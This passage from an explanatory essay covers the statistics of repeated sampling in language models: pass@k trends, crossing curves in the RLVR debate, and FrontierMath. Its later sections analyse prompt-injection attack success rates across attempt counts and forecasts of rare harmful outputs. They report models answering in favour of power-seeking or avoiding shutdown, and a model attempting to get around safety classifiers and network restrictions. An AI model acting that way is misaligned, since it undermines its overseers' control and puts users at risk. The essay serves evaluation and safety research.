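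Stopping sampling at a success also biases the lowest observed success rates upward. At p = 0.00001, the observed rate averages more than 11 times the true rate if sampling stops at the first success and about twice the true rate if it stops at the second. The inflation is greatest for the smallest models, so it flattens the trend. For questions too hard to produce enough passes, Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the probability that the model assigned to the reference answer, using a relation fitted on easier questions. Their forecast for the left tail therefore depends on hard questions following the same relation.

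On some other tests, success rose faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues gave the models eight kinds of deliberately unusual pattern-completion tasks, with 20 questions each. The exponent a increased with model size on five of them. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, leaving too few data points to tell. They suggest that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task and that one that improves faster eventually takes over, but they call their test of this superficial.

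Averaging over questions can produce the same acceleration. Suppose that −log p is 10·M^(−0.1) for one question and 20·M^(−0.5) for another, where M is the model's size divided by the smallest model's size. The average success rate comes mostly from the first question for small models and from the second for large ones. A power law fitted to −log of the average success rate has an exponent of 0.19 over the first tenfold increase in size and 0.41 over the next, although each question's own exponent is constant. Hu and colleagues fitted only averages on these tests because they expected the questions to be similarly difficult.

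### The number of attempts changes the compute trend

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, followed average pass@k over about five orders of magnitude of training compute. They used eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. For each k they fitted

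−log(pass@k) = E + A·C^(−α),

where pass@k is the benchmark average and E is the part that no amount of compute would remove. On GSM8K, E fell from about 2 at one attempt to practically zero by 100 attempts, and α rose from 0.121 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000.

E describes how the Pythia curve bends over the measured range, not a general limit for language models. As a general limit, E = 2 would mean that average pass@1 could never exceed e^(−2), or about 14%, but GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although it had trained on part of the benchmark's training set.

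The larger exponent at large k does not mean that the models improve faster there. Suppose that more compute multiplies every small success rate by the same factor, C^γ. At large k, the failure share depends only on the product k·C^γ, so it is proportional to

(k·C^γ)^(−b) = k^(−b)·C^(−γb).

The compute exponent at large k is then γb, the product of the speed of improvement, γ, and the tail exponent, b. With one attempt and low success rates, the same improvement makes average pass@1 grow as C^γ, so −log(pass@1) falls linearly in log C rather than as a power law. A fitted α can therefore vary with k even if every task improves at the same rate.

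Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the result of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model from models trained with less compute. For k = 1 and k = 100, the forecasts were reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of its compute, with relative errors in −log(pass@k) of about 10%. For k = 10,000, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30, and the relative error settled only somewhere below 100%. When most tasks are solved, −log(pass@k) is small, so even a large relative error in it changes pass@k little. If the true pass@10,000 were 90%, an error of 100% would put the forecast at 81% or at 100%.

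They also tried predicting success from the probability that each model assigned to the reference solutions. The fitted constants in this formula were stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, while those in the compute formula stabilized only over the last two or so. Yet the two formulas' forecasts were about equally accurate, so stable constants alone are not evidence of a better forecast.

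### Are the power laws of training also averages?

As developers increase compute, data or model size, a language model's average error in predicting the next token falls approximately as a power law. Averaging over many curves that each fall faster might explain this, as it explains the power law in repeated sampling. But in repeated sampling, the attempts are independent, so the chance that every attempt at a given task fails must fall exponentially with the number of attempts. No comparable rule determines how a single skill improves with training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis there.

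At the end of their paper on repeated sampling, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the prediction error is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates, so that one power law becomes visible only after enough compute. This could justify the common practice of leaving the smallest models out of a fit. But it assumes that one of the terms is already a power law, so it doesn't explain where the power law comes from.

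Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a more complete mechanism. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that predicting text requires skill number i with a frequency proportional to i^(−(a+1)). Training teaches the most frequently used skills first. If every missing skill costs the same wherever it is needed, the avoidable error after n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the rest,

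Σ i^(−(a+1)) over i > n ≈ n^(−a)/a.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters, and the error falls as that number to the power −a. If each skill needs a fixed number of examples, the rarest skill learned from D examples has a frequency of about 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the error falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). A guesser who knows only how often each answer occurs has the same exponent, because in both cases the remaining error is the total weight of everything rarer than about one in D.

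The mechanism works in an artificial setting. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Performance on each subtask improved suddenly, at different points for different subtasks, while the average error fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

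The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size using six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh that broke the trend. On most tokens, prediction improved gradually or at several model sizes, not in one jump. They attribute this to most tokens depending on several skills. A smooth underlying process would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that such a process may be the simpler explanation.

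Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well by how training on each token would change the model's parameters. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty that they put at 0.2 or more. Since the exponent is −(1 + a), the measured a is 0.24 and the expected a is 0.08, so the test could not have ruled out values of a several times too large.

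Later theoretical papers keep the power law of skill frequencies but explain differently how models learn the skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model accurately predicts the scaling exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and proposes alternatives. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions and suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. We can't tell which explanation is right from the average trend alone, because quite different individual curves can produce it.

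### When two curves cross

Low-success tasks can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 on 60 tasks and p = 0.01 on 40 harder ones. Further training raises p to 0.6 on the 60 easier tasks. It also raises p to 0.05 on 20 of the hard tasks and lowers it to 0.0001 on the other 20.

| Attempts (k) | Average pass@k, original model | Average pass@k, after training |
|---|---|---|
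| 1 | 18% | 37% |
| 10 | 62% | 68% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99.998% | 82% |

The trained model scores twice as high as the original with one attempt, but the original is ahead from 67 attempts onwards. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a user who can make only a few attempts, while the original is better for someone who has a reliable verifier and can make many.

For power-law tails, the crossing point has a formula. If the failure shares are A₁·k^(−b₁) and A₂·k^(−b₂), they are equal at

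k = (A₁/A₂)^(1/(b₁ − b₂)).

With A₁ = 0.9 and A₂ = 0.6, the curves cross at about 58 attempts if the exponents differ by 0.1, and at about 3,300 if they differ by 0.05. In an experiment that stops at 256 attempts, only the first crossing would appear, though the tails are almost the same in both cases. Fitted exponents often have errors larger than 0.05, so they are poor predictors of where two curves will cross.

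Curves can also cross more than once. To find the maximum number of crossings, we compare the fraction of tasks with p below a threshold x under each model. The pass@k curves can cross at most as many times as the difference between these fractions changes sign as x increases. In the example, the trained model has the larger fraction at thresholds up to 0.01 and never at higher thresholds, so the curves can cross at most once. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses similar mathematics to limit the number of crossings between the curves of a model and its trained version.

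### Does reinforcement learning make models lose hard problems?

The best-known dispute over crossing curves concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with the models they started from, called base models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

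The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, average pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

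After RLVR, more problems had observed success rates near 1 and fewer had rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had no successes at all. This is the kind of change that makes curves cross. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the number it can solve. As evidence, they found that the base model also solved nearly all the problems a trained model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

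A lack of successes does not show that a model has lost an ability. If training lowers the success rate per attempt, p, from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts falls from 72% to 12%. The problem would usually move from solved to unsolved, although the trained model can still solve it. This loss matters to someone who makes 128 attempts, but the word "boundary", common in this debate, suggests a sharper change than a drop in probability.

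The sampling settings may also contribute to the gap. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that excludes the least likely next tokens, up to 5% of the total probability at each step. A solution that needs one of these tokens has p = 0, even if the unrestricted model would sometimes write it. Training usually concentrates a model's choices, so the cut-off could exclude more solutions after training. Yue and colleagues also tried a higher temperature for the trained model, to make its outputs as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced variety alone does not explain the gap.

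Wen and colleagues replied by using a stricter measure to ask whether the base models' rare correct answers came from sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of the hardest solved problems. Others disputed the result itself. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* cites ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues argue that longer reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

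*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) suggests that both outcomes occur. It compared models on 1,060 new competition problems, using error bands that cover the whole difference between two curves at once, because a search over many values of k has many chances to find a crossing by accident. The curves of two models with 1.5 billion parameters crossed those of their base models somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but the curves of two models with 7 billion parameters did not.

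The paper also found that problems with the same success rate under the base model had very different success rates after training. The same differences appeared in independent halves of the data, so they were not sampling noise. Success rates on some problems rose several-fold, while on a minority the model settled on a wrong answer. A crossing therefore does not mean that training lowered success rates on hard problems in general. In the example above, half of the hard tasks became easier.

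*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* reports controlled runs on 3,000 further problems with up to 4,096 attempts. Models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, fell behind the base model from about 200 attempts, while models trained to imitate example solutions stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues had seen a similar contrast, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions beating its base model at every k.

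*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives a condition that would reconcile the earlier findings. According to its theorem, a crossing occurs if and only if the losses from training reach a densely populated left tail. The theorem doesn't identify which training runs will cause such losses, which is the practical question.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* proposes a training method that keeps the model from losing problems the base model solves only occasionally, and attributes most of the method's advantage to this protection. It recommends that researchers report how many problems the base model solved and the trained model did not. That count needs careful interpretation, because chance alone moves problems with low success rates in and out of the solved group.

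*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead has a teacher help the model with problems near or beyond the limit of what it can solve in repeated attempts, then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, because the teacher supplies solutions that the model rarely or never finds, and they also found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

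### How much of FrontierMath was within reach?

In October 2025, Epoch AI used repeated runs to estimate how many FrontierMath problems the models of the time could ever solve. The best single run had solved 29% of the 290 problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3. All runs of all models together had solved 57%. Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs would not raise the total above 70%.

The estimate extends the pattern of shrinking gains. For ChatGPT Agent, these were:

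| Runs | Problems solved | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | |
| 2 | 99 | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 117 | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 130 | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 142 | 4.0 points |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the last. If that continued, the next three doublings would add 3, 2 and 1 points, or 6 in all, and later ones would add nothing. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 would gain about 1 more point. Epoch AI added both gains to the 57% and allowed another 6 points for all other models, which makes 70%.

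Subtracting a point from the gain at each doubling guarantees that the curve eventually stops rising. A beta-binomial curve through ChatGPT Agent's first two points predicts 146 solved problems after 16 runs, close to the actual 142. It predicts that this one model would solve 72% after 1,000 runs, whereas Epoch AI's extrapolation ends at about 55%. The 72% is probably too high, because the beta-binomial curve assumes every problem can be solved and the benchmark contained errors. But 16 runs can't rule it out, and Epoch AI noted that the curve might keep growing very slowly without limit.

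The estimate concerned the models of 2025, so scores from 2026 do not test it directly. A newer model might also solve a problem only because Epoch AI had since corrected it. A fair test would rerun the 2025 models many times on the corrected problems.

The harder Tier 4 does show how much a new model can improve on its predecessors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in one run and 8 in two runs combined. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

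Corrections explain only part of that rise, because most of the Tier 4 problems needed none. Prior access may also have contributed, since OpenAI, which developed both models, funded FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48. Even if all 28 remained in the corrected set, along with the two public samples, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least a dozen problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld.

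Extrapolating from repeated runs of GPT-5 Pro would not have predicted this. A beta-binomial curve through its two results has a tail exponent of about 0.08 and would need more than 10²⁰ attempts per problem to reach 97.6%. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two runs, but no plausible number of attempts would have been enough to reach that score.

The left tail depends on the model, its tools and its limits. A successor can have different knowledge, more time to reason or access to a search engine, any of which can turn a negligible success rate into a high one. A general gain in reliability can also be enough. On the 30-step task considered earlier, raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the overall success rate from one in a billion to one in 24. Even with a billion attempts, the old model would have had only about a 60% chance of succeeding at least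 once.

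## What does the spread of success rates imply for rare harmful behaviour?

The mathematics of repeated sampling also applies to outputs that developers want to prevent. A "success" is then an unwanted output, such as a disallowed answer, and p is the probability that a request produces one in a single attempt. The model is safest on requests in the left tail, where p is lowest. Developers also have to worry about the right tail, where a few requests may have a high p.

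### Three measures of risk

If p is the probability that one attempt at a request produces a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is the number of attempts times the mean of p. Requests with a high p can account for most of these outputs even if such requests are rare. The share of requests that produce at least one harmful output within k attempts is the average pass@k, and as k increases, it grows mainly because of requests with p near 1/k. The highest p in a deployment depends only on the upper tail of the distribution of p.

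Suppose a model receives a million different requests. Group A has 100 requests with p = 0.5, group B has 10,000 with p = 0.001, and group C has the rest, with p = 0.000001. The table shows what happens if the developer makes one group completely safe.

| Change | Harmful outputs, one attempt per request | Share of requests with a harmful output in 1,000 attempts | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 0.74% | 0.5 |
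| Group A made safe | 11 | 0.73% | 0.001 |
| Group B made safe | 51 | 0.11% | 0.5 |
| Group C made safe | 60 | 0.64% | 0.5 |

Fixing group A prevents most of the harm from ordinary use but hardly hinders someone who tries each request 1,000 times. Fixing group B does the reverse. Group C contains 99% of the requests but barely affects any column. With a million attempts per request, however, the share in the third column would reach 64%, nearly all of it from group C.

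### Attack rates at several attempt counts

The best public data on the second measure concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Llama, and found that only Anthropic's gave attack success rates for different numbers of attempts.

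In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic still used 1, 10 and 100 attempts in its May 2026 document on Opus 4.8, where the rate was 9.6% after 100 attempts with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts). Anthropic added that its latest models had largely saturated the benchmark. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, replaces that benchmark with one that allows up to 15 attempts, and also reports tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario.

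The last column below shows the rate at k attempts if every scenario had the same p, equal to the one-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | k | Reported rate at k | Rate with one shared p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
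| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 57.5% (23 of 40) | ≈ 100% |

Every reported rate is lower than it would be if all scenarios had the same p, as expected if p varies between them. For the Claude models, the gap is less than 5 percentage points at 10 or 15 attempts and more than 30 at 100 or 200, by which point at least one attempt has already succeeded in the most vulnerable scenarios. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is already about 18 points at 15 attempts. For Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, rounding could explain most of the gap, because a one-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

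The rates for Opus 4.5 are almost exactly what we would see if 63% of scenarios had p = 0.075 and the rest were unbreakable, which would give 4.7%, 34% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A beta-binomial curve through the first two reported rates fits worse, predicting about 85% at 100 attempts. If the unbreakable scenarios had p = 0.0001 instead, the rate at 100 attempts would rise by less than half a point, but the rate at 10,000 attempts would be 86% instead of 63%.

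The computer-use test of Opus 5 is the clearest example of successes being concentrated. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each.

Such bunching could also occur if all the scenarios were equally hard at the start. The automated attacker refines its attacks as it goes, so if it happens to find one that works and reuses it, the successes will cluster in that scenario. Anthropic ran the test in four configurations, with and without extended thinking and extra safeguards, and the attacker succeeded in exactly one scenario in each. Anthropic does not report whether it was the same scenario every time. If it was, that would be good evidence that the scenarios differ in vulnerability, because the chance of this would be only one in 2,744 if all 14 were equally vulnerable.

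Learning from earlier attempts can also make the curve climb faster, so a gap between the reported rate and the rate for a shared p doesn't measure the spread of p precisely unless the attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their forecasts, which assume independent attempts with a fixed p.

The spread of p also depends on what counts as an attempt. The newer benchmark draws on 1,130 recorded attacks. If each attempt uses one of these chosen at random, a scenario's p is its average over all of them. If every attempt repeats the same attack, differences between attacks widen the spread of p and lower the rate at 15 attempts.

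Safeguards can improve one measure of risk while another gets worse. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.8, extra safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios with at least one success rose from 50% to 57.1%. Anthropic traces the increase to one scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. With only 14 scenarios, that increase is well within chance.

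Attacks in benchmarks and by automated attackers also face fewer constraints than real attacks usually do. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't normally know the details of the system they are targeting, and that they are more likely to be noticed if they make repeated attempts. The success rate at 200 attempts describes a real threat only if an attacker can make that many.

### What a clean test rules out

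A test with no harmful outputs gives only an upper limit on risk, and the limit depends on how the testers divided their attempts among requests. Suppose they choose 1,000 requests at random from those the model will receive and make 100 attempts at each, and none of the 100,000 outputs is harmful. The average p of these 1,000 requests is then below 0.00003 at 95% confidence, by the pooled limit given earlier.

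Without an assumption about how p varies, the upper limit on the mean p in deployment is 0.003, a hundred times higher than that limit. If 0.3% of all requests always produced a harmful output and the rest never did, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all the harmful ones about 5% of the time, and more attempts at the sampled requests wouldn't help.

Spreading the same 100,000 attempts over 100,000 different requests removes this problem:

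| What a clean test still allows (95% confidence) | 1,000 requests, 100 attempts each | 100,000 requests, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean p in deployment | up to 0.003 | up to 0.00003 |
| Harmful outputs in a million single-attempt requests | up to 3,000 | up to 30 |
| Share of requests with a harmful output within 100 attempts | up to 0.3% | up to 0.3% |

The second design is as good on the last measure because 100 attempts can raise the share of affected requests to at most 100 times the mean p. But it requires 100,000 representative requests, which may be harder to obtain than 100,000 outputs. Repeated attempts are still useful for estimating p on particular requests.

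Neither design gives much information about the risk from a very persistent attacker. If every request had p = 0.00003, either test would have a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs, yet 100,000 attempts at any one request would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

Ruling out a single harmful output in deployment takes a test larger than the deployment. For a 95% chance of no harmful outputs in a billion requests, the mean p has to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes a test of about 58 billion requests with no harmful outputs. Tests can't be that large, so any claim of such a low rate has to rest on extrapolation or on safeguards outside the model.

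Low rates measured in actual use can also add up to many cases. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That still allows up to 100 cases per million outputs, and monitoring may miss some.

### Extrapolating the largest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from an evaluation in which no request has a high p. They use probabilities, which contain more information than a record of whether each output was harmful. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, without sampling that answer. They can measure p = 10⁻⁸ this way, even though sampling would need hundreds of millions of attempts.

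The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and can take any value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, under which the logarithm of the fraction of requests above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. If p_n is the value that only one request in n exceeds, the line implies

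−log(p_n) ≈ A·n^(−c),

where A and c are positive constants. The formula resembles the one for average pass@k, but here n counts different requests.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has p above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has p above 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, and the formula multiplies it by the same factor, 0.75, for every further tenfold increase in requests. The last column shows the forecasts if the value for one request in 1,000 had been about three times higher.

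| Requests (n) | Forecast of p_n from 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ | Forecast from 10⁻⁸ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.016 |

A threefold change in one measured value changes the forecasts by a factor of five or six. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecasts less sensitive, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a limitation.

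In their main test, another model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, for two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They also forecast the fraction of requests with p above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, and the probability of at least one harmful output when each of up to 500,000 requests gets one attempt. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p across all the requests in the evaluation.

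The table converts their average errors, which they measured in powers of ten, into factors.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p | 50 | 250 |
| Fraction of requests above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 requests | 20 | 300 |

The log-normal method does badly because its fit depends mostly on ordinary requests, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. For the same reason, a beta distribution that forecasts average pass@k well may be wrong about the highest p. The highest p depends on the upper end of the distribution, but the tail exponent describes the safest requests, which are at the lower end.

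An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but the errors were very uneven. 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger evaluations were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 requests to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal, so it erred more often on the side of caution.

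These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact answer, which understates the risk because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 requests and checking for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. The error was smaller partly because the probabilities were higher, since a forecast of 0.2 can be too low by at most a factor of five.

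Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user asks for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. When no instructions in the evaluation had pushed the probability of the unwanted answer above 0.5, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on 0.18 for the log-normal method. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

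The method cannot detect a separate group of dangerous requests that the evaluation missed. In the earlier example with three groups, 1,000 randomly chosen requests have only a 9.5% chance of including any from group A. The ten highest probabilities would usually be 0.001 or less, and we could not infer from them that one request in 10,000 has p = 0.5.

Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of requests need only slightly more extrapolation than they tested. But forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six powers of ten, and their tests of the highest p covered at most about three. When they used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing test requests, the method tended to overestimate, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. Extending the forecasts by another three powers of ten could make this bias much worse.

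### When the mix of requests changes

Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and the deployment draw requests from the same distribution. If the mix of requests differs, the mean p in deployment is the mean p for each type of request, weighted by how common that type is in deployment. Changing these weights can affect the overall mean more than a change to the model would.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which come through material the agent reads. If 1% of attacks are indirect, these rates give an average of 0.09%. If half are indirect, the average for the same model is 1.9%, about 22 times as high. Neither average is the probability of a breach in real use, as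 TechRepublic notes, because the attacks come from OpenAI's test environments.

An average over a fixed test set can also hide which kinds of request produce the most harmful responses. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the additional safeguards it uses in production. With no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of its responses were harmless, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Most of the difference came from a single area, illegal substances. The difference between the models would therefore be smaller on a service that rarely receives such requests and larger on one that specialises in them. With the system prompt for Anthropic's own chat service, Fable 5.1's harmless rate rose to 99.53%, so its rate of harmful responses fell by a factor of about 11.

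A model that resists every attack in one setting can still fail in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts.

Attackers also change the mix deliberately. Gray Swan's automated attacker at first found no successful attacks in coding against Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models. In the May 2026 tests, the stronger version succeeded in 57.5% of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. More attempts with the original attacker could have tightened the upper limit on its own success rate, but not on the stronger attacker's.

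Developers can correct for a known change in the mix of requests by reweighting their results. If a type of request makes up 1% of the evaluation but 5% of the deployment, each result for it should count about five times as much. This works only for types of request that the evaluation includes, and large weights make the estimate noisier because a few test requests represent a large share of the traffic.
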